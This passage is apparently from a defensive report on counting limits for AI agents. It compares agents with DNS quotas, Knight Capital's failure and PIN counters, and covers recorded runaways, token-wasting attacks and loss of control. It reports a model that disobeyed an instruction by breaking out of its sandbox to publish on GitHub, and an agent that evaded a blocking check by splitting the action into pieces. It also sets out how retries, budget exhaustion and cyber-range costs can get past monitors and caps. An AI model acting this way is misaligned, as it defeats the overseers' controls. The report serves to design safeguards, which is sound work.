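Version 9.20.1 also corrected errors that had made the limit on queries ineffective, but that limit still restarted after each alias. With the numbers in the last row, a resolver with no overall limit could follow 11 aliases and make 50 queries for each of the 12 names, or 600 in total. The overall limit stops it at 200. With that limit in place, ISC could raise the limit per name from 32 to 50, which leaves more room for ordinary but complicated requests.

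Agent developers could make the same trade by setting a firm shared budget for the whole tree of agents. The caps on individual agents could then be fairly generous, because they would no longer be the only protection against the worst case.

Quotas still blocked some legitimate requests. In *odd increase in SERVFAIL with "misc failure" reason*, an Unbound user reported occasional failures to resolve names such as www.paypal.com, all of which resolved on a later attempt. The user traced some of the failures to a new overall quota. Changing how much the resolver could store, without changing the quota, stopped most of the failures. A reply in the BIND discussion *twice as many RRs in 9.20?* advised operators to choose the limit according to their own clients, threats and resources.

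In a 2026 development version, ISC also reduced the number of name servers that BIND processes per referral from 20 to 13. It chose 13 because that is how many root servers, the ones at the top of the system, fit into a classic DNS packet. This is a better basis than most agent caps have, because it starts from the largest need the system was designed to meet.

*DNS Work Amplification* (Duan, Xu and Perrig, 2026) reports that almost 40 years after the first DNS standard, the standards still do not specify which actions count toward a request's limit, when counters reset or whether separate limits are safe in combination. New features can also introduce work that the existing limits don't cover. Agent frameworks have developed the same problems in only a few years.

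An attacker can also get around a per-request quota by sending many requests to many resolvers and staying within the quota on each request. To address this, Duan et al. (2024) recommended limiting the rate of queries that a resolver sends to each name server. In tests with BIND, such limits reduced the load on the server under attack. BIND already had this feature, but operators had to switch it on.

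### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because a count that used to stop its trading software no longer did. The company handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. These facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets.

Knight's order router took a large "parent" order from a customer and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had filled the parent. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold so far and stopped when the parent order was complete. The failure took nine years to develop:

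1. In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, programmers moved the counting function to another part of the router. They did not test whether Power Peg still stopped correctly.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch which had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. On August 1, orders with that switch reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. It sent child orders continuously, with no working count to stop it.

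The 212 affected parent orders led to four million trades in 154 stocks, almost 19,000 trades per parent order and nearly 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build a limit that worked, because one of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

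People had other chances to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not usually review such messages. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because those servers still had the old code and began to run it too.

Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced that it was the first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. In its order, the SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. It also objected that Knight's existing controls checked orders before they entered the router, when the rule called for a check immediately before orders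 went to the market.

The case involved no attacker and did not depend on how clever the software was, so its lessons apply directly to agents. A cap can stop working when somebody reorganizes the harness, and nobody will notice as long as agents finish normally. Developers can guard against this by running a test agent into its cap after every change to the harness. They should also connect every limit to an automatic stop at the last point before an action takes effect, such as the gateway that sends emails or payments, because a person watching a dashboard cannot react in time to stop an agent that acts many times a second.

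### Attempt counters in hardware

Limits on PIN and passcode attempts may be the most successful counting limits in everyday use. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so a computer that could try ten a second would test them all in less than 17 minutes. If a bank card locks after three wrong attempts, a thief who guesses at random has a 0.03% chance of success. The real chance is higher because many people choose obvious numbers, but the limit still makes a very weak secret useful.

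A cap of three PIN attempts on a bank card works because the owner needs only one or two, while a thief needs thousands. The cap rarely locks out the owner, and the bank can replace the card when it does. Few limits on agents have such a large gap between legitimate and harmful use.

The count is also stored where the guesser cannot change it. On a bank card, the same tamper-resistant chip holds the PIN, checks the guess and keeps the count. Many phones use a separate security chip for this. If the count were in ordinary memory, a thief could copy the memory, make a few guesses and restore the copy to reset the count. In 2016, a researcher at the University of Cambridge did this with an iPhone 5c, an older model without such a chip. A careful design also records each attempt before checking the guess, so that cutting the power after a wrong answer does not restore the attempt. Shared budgets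 follow the same principle when they reserve a tool call before the agent makes it.

Finally, the thief cannot get a new identity, because there is no second copy of the card with a count of zero. The protection is much weaker for online accounts, where an attacker can try one common password once on each of 100,000 accounts. If one person in 1,000 uses that password, the attacker gets into about 100 accounts. A website can respond by also counting attempts across all accounts, which is another way to widen the scope of the count.

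Attempt limits can cause harm when strangers can trigger them. Anybody who knows a username can lock its owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. Many websites therefore make people wait longer after each failure instead of blocking the account. Similarly, if a person is available to restart an AI agent, its developer can have the limit pause the agent instead of stopping it permanently, which does less damage when somebody triggers the limit deliberately.

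### Which harms a quota can limit

Quotas work well when the harm comes from repetition. One extra process or DNS query does no damage, and a server becomes unavailable only when there are thousands of them. Costs grow with every unit of work, and the chance of guessing a PIN grows with every attempt. Knight's loss also accumulated over many trades, at an average of about $115 each, so a working limit on the number of trades would have kept it small.

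Quotas protect confidentiality and integrity poorly, because a single act can do all the damage. A limit of 500 processes does not stop a program from reading a private file, which takes only one process. Similarly, a limit on queries does not stop a DNS resolver from accepting one false address and sending users to a criminal's website.

A quota can still reduce bulk theft. If an employee account can read only 100 customer records a day, the quota doesn't protect the first 100 customers, but copying 10,000 records takes at least 100 days, and somebody may notice before then.

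### How far the comparisons apply to agents

A fork bomb is a good model for a runaway tree of agents because neither adapts to the limit. A process limit also protects availability against an agent that plans, because the agent cannot run more than its 500 processes at once and other users can continue to work. But the agent can choose what those processes do, and the limit is the same whether they run tests or attack another machine.

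DNS is a closer comparison for an agent that looks for gaps, because human attackers study the counting rules and adapt. Four years after Afek and colleagues published their attack, researchers discovered that separate limits multiplied. An agent that can read a harness's source code might find a similar combination much faster. An agent with a shell may also be able to access the counter, whereas DNS attackers can only send requests and data to a resolver.

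Container users resemble AI agents most closely. They run their own code inside the system, have legitimate access to shared services and can try many actions to find ones that don't count against their quota. Gao and colleagues had to look for these gaps deliberately, and the people who built control groups had missed them for years. There is little reason to assume that a newer budget for agents has fewer gaps.

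The PIN comparison applies only to a few things that agents do. Ordinary tool calls do not meet its conditions, because legitimate tasks can need hundreds of calls and a new session is cheap. It fits better when an agent has to keep trying to get past a single barrier, such as a monitor that blocks harmful actions. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of them and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

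1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, while one that must stop after three blocked attempts has a 3% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and an agent that learns from each refusal could do better. Still, legitimate work should rarely lead to many blocked actions, so a low cap would cause few false stops if the monitor seldom blocks harmless actions. The count of blocked actions would have to be kept out of the agent's reach and carry over to new sessions, like the count of wrong PINs on a bank card.

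## Recorded runaways and tests with attackers

Several companies and individuals have described agents that ran up large bills before anybody stopped them. These accounts give little technical detail, but usually enough to estimate which limit would have stopped the agent and how much money it would have saved. Researchers have also tested agents against attackers who try to waste their calls and tokens. A cap limits how much such an attacker can waste, but the attacker can also stop the agent's work by using up the cap.

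### An accounting agent that spent $50,000

The largest of these bills comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consulting business. A global financial services company had given an agent the job of reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells what happened:

1. The agent came across a corrupted empty value in a record.
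2. It called a formatting tool to handle the record, and the tool failed.
3. The agent neither stopped nor asked a person for help. It kept trying to force a correction.
4. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live business transactions.

No attacker was involved. The agent made at least four requests a second, at an average of about $3.30 each. If every request was a separate tool call in the same run, a cap on tool calls would have stopped the agent early:

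| Cap on tool calls | Time until the stop | Charges by then |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 seconds | $200 |
| 1,000 | 4 minutes | $3,300 |
| None | Under an hour | $50,000 |

A turn cap might have worked less well, because each turn probably included many requests. A model usually needs several seconds to respond, so an agent can hardly take four turns a second, and Churchill describes each attempt as a burst of calls. If each turn took five seconds, the agent would have taken 720 turns in the hour, with about 21 requests in each. OpenAI's default cap of 10 turns would then have stopped it after 50 seconds and about $700. Google's default cap of 500 model calls would have let it run for 42 minutes and spend about $35,000.

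A spending cap at the cloud provider would have fallen in between. If the cap took effect ten minutes late, as Google's monthly caps can, the agent could have spent another $8,300 after reaching it.

A limit on consecutive failures may have worked best here. A reconciliation agent that fails five times in a row on the same record is unlikely to succeed on the sixth try, so a limit of five would have ended the loop within seconds and caused few false stops.

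None of these limits would have fully protected the company's transactions, because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases. Churchill recommends letting such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check applies. Under that arrangement, the loop would still have wasted money but could not have changed live records.

### A cloud bill from a few repeated deployments

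In May 2026, a hobbyist's agent ran up a $6,531.30 bill with Amazon Web Services (AWS) in about 24 hours. Its task was to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. According to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The agent instead rented five machines with 48 processors each. When the deployment ran into errors, the agent submitted the same template again, and each retry created more machines and load balancers. These duplicates made up most of the bill. AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

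A cap on turns or tool calls would have done little to limit the bill, because an agent can rent a whole group of machines with one call, and the machines keep costing money after the agent stops. The bill grew by an average of $272 an hour. If a turn cap had ended the run after the first hour, most of the charges could still have accumulated while the operator slept.

Several other counters would have worked better. A check for identical calls could have stopped the agent at its second or third submission of the template. A cap of one call to the deployment tool would have prevented the duplicates but allowed the original five machines. A quota of 16 processors for the whole account would have blocked even the first deployment, which required 240. Like the Linux limit on processes, this quota applies to the scarce resource itself, however many calls the agent uses to request it.

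### Codex users who lost their allowances

On June 25, 2026, several developers found that a single message to Codex had used up their entire allowance. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI traced the problem to automatic code reviews that ran far too often, a fault in how Codex split up tasks that created extra subtasks, and failed work that kept retrying in the background. OpenAI reversed the changes responsible and restored everyone's allowance twice within 48 hours.

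Here the allowance on each account did stop the waste, but it also stopped everything else the user wanted to do with Codex. A turn cap on the main agent would probably not have stopped the problem, because the reviews and retries ran in the background, outside that agent's loop. A budget for each message, covering all the work the message set off, would have worked better. If one message could use at most 5% of the allowance, the fault would have used up 5% before somebody noticed it.

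The count was also wrong. Huxiu reports that the system attributed some of the review traffic to other models and recorded requests that had never finished. A harness that enforces a limit using a faulty count can stop people who have done nothing unusual.

An agent can use as many tokens while waiting as it does while working. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* analyzes 3,808 Codex sessions. Half of the input tokens went to 52 sessions that used a "goal mode", which restarts the model 0.03 seconds after every turn. On average, each used about 72 times as many input tokens as an ordinary session. When the agent was waiting, the mode required it to keep checking, and each check sent the model hundreds of thousands of tokens of earlier text.

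A token cap on the whole session would have limited these sessions, while a cap that resets with every restart would not. But the session cap would also have ended sessions where the agent had a good reason to wait. A better design would have the harness pause the agent and wake it when the job it is waiting for is done, with the token cap as a backup.

### Harm at ordinary speed

Some failures don't involve enough calls to trigger a limit. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the Codex user lasertiger reports that a request to reboot a server ended with a wrecked system and a cost of more than $10,000. This is a single unconfirmed account, but a few commands can do that much damage.

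*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorized security test. The assistant then copied sensitive code to an outside account that the testers controlled. Copying code is part of such an assistant's normal work, and the theft may have taken only a few tool calls.

Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach* counts roughly 17,600 recorded actions in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, spread across many short-lived sandboxes over about four and a half days. That averages about 160 actions an hour, compared with over 15,000 an hour for the accounting agent. A rate limit of 1,000 actions an hour would have stopped the accounting agent within minutes, but the break-in's average rate was well below that limit.

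### What the recorded cases leave out

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. It shows that such accidents happen in many places, but not how often, because nobody knows how many agent runs went well over the same period. People are also more likely to report a $50,000 bill than a $40 one, so the typical runaway probably costs much less than the ones described here. Cyera and Mandiant both sell security services, which gives them a reason to publicize dramatic cases, though not necessarily to exaggerate them.

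The record includes almost no runaways that a cap stopped. If the accounting agent had stopped after 60 calls, the company would have lost $200 and Mandiant would have had nothing to investigate. Expensive runaways therefore nearly always involve a missing or badly placed cap, regardless of how often caps prevent runaways.

Relux Works' figures are more informative in one respect, because they cover all the sessions in an archive, not just the alarming ones. But they come from one firm and one product. Companies that run many agents already have the logs, and could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how often their caps stop a run and how many of the stopped runs were stuck.

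### An attack that fits under a turn cap

Experiments avoid the problem of selection, because the researchers decide which runs to count. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested an attack by a malicious tool provider. The agent reaches the tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. The provider changes only the text that the agent reads, and this gets the agent to call the tool several times and write very long requests. The tool then returns the correct result, so a high bill may be the only sign of the attack that the user sees.

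The researchers tried this on six models with 464 queries from two collections, ToolBench and BFCL. Each query normally needed a single tool. These are the results for BFCL:

| Model | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, attacked | Increase | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 times | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 times | 93.9% |
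| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 times | 83.3% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 times | 92.4% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 times | 82.7% |

An attack succeeded if the agent made the repeated, lengthy calls and still completed the user's task. The 658-fold increase that has attracted the most attention is so large because Mistral Large normally needed only 87 tokens. The attack on that model produced fewer tokens than any other in the table. Absolute token counts are more useful for setting a limit, and they were fairly similar across the models.

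The attack used about six tool calls per query. With one more turn for the closing answer, that is below every default turn cap in the frameworks compared earlier, including OpenAI's cap of 10. The cost came from the length of each response:

output tokens ≤ turns × maximum tokens per response

The experiment allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response, so a cap of 10 turns would permit 163,840 tokens. If the developer reduced the maximum to 2,000 tokens per response, 10 turns would permit only 20,000. The lower maximum suits an agent that looks up orders or train times, since its requests are short. A coding agent that writes whole files needs longer responses, so its developer would have to rely more on a cap on total tokens for the run.

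Zhou and colleagues tested limits on tool calls and on tokens per session. The limits capped the cost, but the attack still succeeded against most models, even under tight limits, because it adapted to use as much of the allowance as possible. The researchers conclude that such limits slow the abuse but don't detect or prevent it.

That is accurate, but it understates how much the limits help. The success rate records only whether the agent made wasteful calls, not how much they wasted. For example, a cap of 5,000 output tokens would have reduced the largest increase from 658 times the normal amount to 57 times. The attack would still count as a success, even though the cap prevented over 90% of the waste.

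Monitors did worse. Two models trained to judge whether a conversation is safe, and the agent's own model when asked whether it should abort, flagged the attack less than 3% of the time. They probably missed it because the long calls looked like a required part of using the tool and contained nothing dangerous.

The attack also affected people who weren't using the malicious tool. Other work on the same hardware ran at about half its normal speed because the long responses took up shared memory. A cap on one customer's spending protects that customer's money, but the hardware operator needs its own limit.

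The experiment used a simulated agent, and the tools returned placeholder results. Results might differ for longer tasks with several tools, since an agent with an alternative could abandon a tool that kept requiring more input. *Clawdrain* (2026) examines the same kind of attack against OpenClaw agents.

### A token budget tested against three attacks

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, built a defense against attacks that waste tokens and compared it with an agent that lacked it. The defense works as follows:

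1. Before the run, trusted software divides the task into steps and fixes how they depend on one another. The agent cannot add steps.
2. Each step gets one allowance of tokens, based largely on what similar tasks used when nobody was attacking. Retrying the step or renaming the agent doesn't renew the allowance.
3. A gateway reserves tokens before each model call and charges the actual amount afterward.
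4. The software considers a step finished only when the business's own records show the required result, whatever the agent or a tool reports.
5. If a step uses up its allowance or gets stuck, the software suspends it. The agent can continue only by drawing on a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the total budget and never refills. It gets at most three recovery attempts per run.

The gateway also caps each run at 100 model calls and 400 tool calls. A run can last at most 35 minutes, and a tool call at most two minutes.

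The test used 127 customer service tasks, such as changing an airline booking or fixing a phone plan. The comparison agent had the same plan for each task, 100-step cap and overall deadline, but no token allowances, gateway or recovery pool. The next table gives the average tokens per task when the agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash and each attack was at its strongest.

| Attack | Without the defense | With the defense | Reduction | Change in tasks solved |
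|---|---|---|---|---|
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | 211,000 | 76.9% | −3 points |
| Misleading text, added up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | −14 points |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | +5 points |

The defense saved the most tokens against the oversized result, an attack that needs only one tool call. The harness sends the result back to the model on every later turn, so one long result can multiply the token use of the whole run. The comparison agent had a cap of 100 steps but still used about five times as many tokens under this attack as it did without one. The savings must have come from other parts of the defense, most likely the token allowances and the limit on the size of tool results.

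The false errors come closest to an ordinary runaway, and here the defense saved only 5.1%. There was little to save, since an agent that received at most four false errors used 22% more tokens than usual, far less than the accounting agent in its endless loop. The test therefore provides little evidence about the situation in which counting limits should help most.

Overall, agents did not solve fewer ordinary tasks with the defense. When not under attack, agents using Qwen solved 76% of the tasks with or without the defense, while agents using a DeepSeek model solved 83% without it and 86% with it. Token use changed by less than 2% for both models. Results in individual areas ranged from a five-point drop to a ten-point gain, but the ten-point gain was on the airline test, where it amounted to only two of 20 tasks.

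This is one of the few controlled comparisons available, but Chen and colleagues switched on the whole defense at once and did not vary the caps of 100 and 400 calls, so the effect of the caps alone is unknown. A more useful experiment would run the same agents and attacks under several caps, change nothing else, and report both the cost and the share of finished tasks. The defense also depends on knowing the steps of a task in advance and being able to check them in business records, which is realistic for a refund but hard for an open-ended research or coding project.

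### Spending an agent's budget to stop its work

When an agent has a fixed budget, an attacker can waste the budget in order to stop the agent. Chen and colleagues list this among the aims of the attackers they consider, and they measured its effect by removing the recovery pool. The figures are for Qwen and average over all strengths of each attack:

| Attack | Tasks solved with recovery | Tasks solved without recovery |
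|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool result | 64% | 23% |
| Misleading text | 58% | 21% |
| False timeout errors | 55% | 31% |

With strict allowances and no recovery, the attacks prevented more than two-thirds of the tasks from succeeding, while the same agents solved 76% without attacks. The attacks alone caused some of these failures, since even an agent not bound by allowances solved only 57% of the tasks under the strongest misleading text and 43% under the most false errors. A hard stop at the first limit would have made the attacker's job much easier, because adding a small recovery pool raised the success rate by 24 to 41 percentage points. The agents used less than 40% of that pool.

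The damage also depends on who shares the budget. Suppose a company's support agents share 100,000 tool calls a day, with a cap of 50 per conversation, though an ordinary conversation takes ten. An attacker who pushes every conversation to its cap can use up the day's budget with 2,000 conversations, and then no customer gets help for the rest of the day. If the company also limits each customer account to 200 calls a day, the attacker needs 500 accounts to do this. How much protection the limit gives depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

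Monitors need a token budget that the agent's inputs cannot use up. Otherwise, an attacker could send the agent enough long, harmless tasks to exhaust the monitor's tokens. The harness would then have to stop everything or let actions through unchecked.

Outsiders can have good reasons to try this too. Cross reports that DN42's users tried to exhaust an agent scanning their network with misleading replies and traps meant to fill its context window, but it kept running. A strict token cap might have let them stop it, but would also let strangers stop a useful agent.

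### Stopping halfway

A cap can also do harm without an attacker, by stopping an agent in the middle of a change. Suppose an agent limited to 60 tool calls is correcting a ledger by moving a $400 payment from the wrong account to the right one. Its 60th call takes the $400 off the wrong account. Adding the money to the right account would take a 61st call, which the cap blocks, so the ledger is left $400 short.

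The simplest protection is a tool that makes both changes in one database transaction, which either completes or has no effect. The cap can then stop the agent before or after the correction but not in between. Coding agents can get similar protection by working on a separate copy of the project, which a person or an automated test merges only when the work is complete.

When a change involves several companies or services and no single transaction covers it, the harness can reserve a few calls for finishing or undoing what the agent has started. The reserve should cover only a short list of cleanup actions, because otherwise it raises the cap. The harness can also do some of the cleanup itself. If it had recorded each machine that the DN42 agent rented, it could have shut them all down when it stopped the agent.

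Restarting after a stop has its own dangers, since the last action may or may not have taken effect. Chen and colleagues' software checks the business's records before it lets an interrupted agent continue:

- If the action never happened, the agent may try it again with its original permissions.
- If the action succeeded, the software keeps the result and does not repeat it.
- If the outcome is unknown, the software has to establish it first. If it can't, the agent may not retry.

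The software also builds a new context for the agent from verified records, leaving out any content it has isolated as suspect. If the agent resumed with its full history, it would still see the attacker's text and might waste the recovery pool as well.

In the tests with Qwen, this process eventually completed 81% of the steps that entered recovery after an oversized tool result, 77% after misleading text and 59% after false errors. The rest stayed unfinished, and a person would need to find out what those steps had already changed.

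## What counting limits can do against loss of control

A cap on tool calls would have stopped the accounting agent because the agent did nothing to avoid one. An agent that pursues something its operators forbid may learn about the cap and plan around it. Against such an agent, a counting limit might still cap the scale of the harm, give people time to notice, force a pause for a human decision, or raise an alarm. These benefits depend on different conditions, so a limit that provides one may provide none of the others.

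OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent of this kind. OpenAI was testing an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to publish on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its result. Earlier models had given up at this step. The goal was harmless, but the model disobeyed an explicit instruction and bypassed a technical barrier to reach it.

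### Capping the scale of harm

A counting limit restricts harm according to this bound:

total harm ≤ cap × worst harm from one counted event

A counting limit can bound total harm only if the counter covers every session and sub-agent that contributes and no single event can be catastrophic. A daily quota on customer records, for example, can limit gradual theft, but it guarantees nothing if one call can publish the whole database.

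Severe acts often need preparation, though, and a cap can interrupt it. The upload to GitHub was a single act, but it came after an hour of searching. The protection depends on how much the preparation costs, which can be very little. In one experiment, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had models look for weaknesses in a shared computer system. One model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data, using less than £150 of tokens. Few companies would set a cap low enough to prevent that.

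### What models can do with smaller budgets

Harder attacks need larger budgets, so a cap may still keep some of them out of reach. AISI has measured this in two kinds of test. In each of its narrow tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps together. The table combines results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* with those from a later test AISI published in December 2026.

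| Test | Model | Allowed or spent per attempt | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six longest narrow tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 2.5 million tokens allowed | All six, every time |
| Six longest narrow tasks | GPT-5.5 | 2.5 million tokens allowed | Five of six, every time |
| Six longest narrow tasks | GPT-5.5 | No cap | All six, every time |
| The Last Ones (range) | Claude Mythos Preview | Up to 100 million tokens allowed | 6 of 10 attempts |
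| The Last Ones (range) | GPT-5.5 | Up to 100 million tokens allowed | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower (range) | Claude Mythos Preview | Up to 100 million tokens allowed | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy (range) | GPT-6 Astra | Median of $429 spent | 11 of 11 completed attempts |
| Zero Energy (range) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Median of $168 spent | 12 of 12 attempts |

AISI estimates that the six longest narrow tasks would each take a human expert at least eight hours. A cap of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI considers relatively low, stopped only one of the two models, and on just one of these tasks.

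The cap matters more on long operations. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The same analysis estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on narrow tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rises to about 14 hours. The two-hour figure is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores on eight-hour tasks. It comes from a curve fitted to many tasks, and AISI has only six eight-hour tasks, so neither result deserves much weight alone.

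Between these extremes, a lower cap helps only gradually. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the testing company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the illustrative example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. This is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Cutting this model's cap from 50 million tokens to 25 million would lower its success rate only from 30% to about 25%, but it would halve the tokens available for legitimate work.

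Some kinds of legitimate work would lose little under tight limits. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed finished runs and worked out what each would have achieved with a lower budget. Success rose with the budget on Cybench, a set of offensive security tasks, but a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive security work. If this pattern held generally, a company could cap its defensive agents tightly with almost no loss in performance, but the evidence comes from only two benchmarks.

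How a developer divides the budget also matters. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long attempt with several shorter, independent ones. Splitting the budget worked worst on tasks where the agent changes a lasting environment, such as a software project. Forcing an agent to start over should therefore weaken it on complicated operations if it cannot continue from notes.

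An agent that does something forbidden alongside its assigned work must use the same token budget for both. If the assigned work takes 25 million tokens of a 50-million-token cap, 25 million remain, which was too few for any tested model to finish The Last Ones. The agent could save tokens by neglecting its assigned work, but someone might notice and ask why it wasn't done.

### Why falling costs weaken a fixed cap

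AISI meant its Zero Energy test to stay difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the test simulates a company network with stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in. Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median solve took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours.

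Suppose a company had capped each run at $200. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429, so at most five of its 11 solves could have fit under the cap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was $168, so at least six of its 12 would have fit. The same cap would have given the company much less protection after it upgraded to the next model.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time or tokens. The figures therefore don't show what breaking into a real company would cost, but the drop from one model to the next is informative because both faced the same network.

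The cost of a task falls because newer models need fewer tokens for it and because tokens get cheaper. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* assumes equal token prices and still finds that successful attacks cost substantially less than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Models' need for fewer tokens weakens caps on both tokens and dollars, while falling token prices weaken only caps on dollars.

Prices can differ greatly between models. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI paid about $85 for a cyber range test of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. A $10 cap would allow about 12 million tokens with Opus and 840 million with DeepSeek. On narrow tasks that both could solve reliably, Opus 4.5 cost about $12.50 per task and DeepSeek 28 cents. AISI found the two about equally capable on such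 tasks, although DeepSeek's model came out five months later.

A company could lower its caps as models become more efficient. But its employees are probably giving agents larger tasks at the same time, as Codex users have done, so they will want the caps raised. Generous caps also seem to lose their value faster than tight ones. When AISI measured progress with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, the trend in the length of tasks models could complete was about 60% steeper.

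The safest response is to test each new model on dangerous tasks with the same budget it will have once deployed. If the model completes a task within that budget, the company should not count the cap as protection against that task.

### Buying time to notice

A limit buys time only if it slows the agent down. A cap of 1,000 tool calls per run doesn't, because an agent might make them all in ten minutes. A rate limit does, and so does a cap on the number of agents running at once. Before people notice a problem, the agent can make

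actions before detection = actions per hour × hours until somebody notices

The break-in at Hugging Face averaged about 160 actions an hour. With a detection delay of 12 hours, that pace allows about 1,920 actions. A rate limit of 20 an hour would reduce this to 240, but legitimate work that normally runs at 160 actions an hour would take eight times as long.

Extra time helps only if someone is monitoring the agent. An agent left unattended from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. has 16 hours, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy. Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a rule requiring a review at least every four hours would have interrupted all of its runs. The rule would also interrupt all long overnight work, which is a large part of why such agents are useful. It makes more sense for agents that can reach sensitive systems than for an agent proving theorems in a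 sealed sandbox.

Even quick detection can come too late. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorized post on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite the model's method, including one by an agent running Claude Opus 4.7. Slowing the agent down would have delayed the post without changing the result. Rate limits work better against harm that builds up over many acts. For an act that nobody can reverse, the delay should come just before the act takes effect. For example, a system could hold every public post for an hour so that a person can cancel it.

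### Forcing a pause

A cap can also bring in a person to decide whether a run should continue. This works only if software cannot renew the budget, the person sees enough of the history to judge the run, and the run ends if nobody answers.

However, people may approve renewals by habit. Suppose a cap pauses 200 runs a month and one of them is working against the company. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 199 times out of 200, and may not hear about the one mistake for months. The reviewer may also be the person who asked for the work. In OpenAI's system, a monitor can pause a suspicious session and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false. Users know best what they asked for, but they are waiting for the result, which gives them a reason to let a productive run continue.

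Combining the cap with a monitor makes careful review more realistic. A monitor that flags 80% of harmful runs and 2% of harmless ones would flag about four harmless runs among the 200 paused, and probably the harmful one. A reviewer could then spend an hour on each of those five and two minutes on each of the others, for a total of 11.5 hours. Without the monitor, the same time would allow less than four minutes per run. These numbers are invented. A capable agent might fool the monitor, but a person would still review every run the cap pauses.

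The reviewer also needs to see the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI describes a case in which a check blocked an action the model attempted, and the model then did it in pieces that the check did not recognize. OpenAI concludes that each step of a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A reviewer who sees only the last few calls before the pause would find this hard to notice.

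### Raising an alarm

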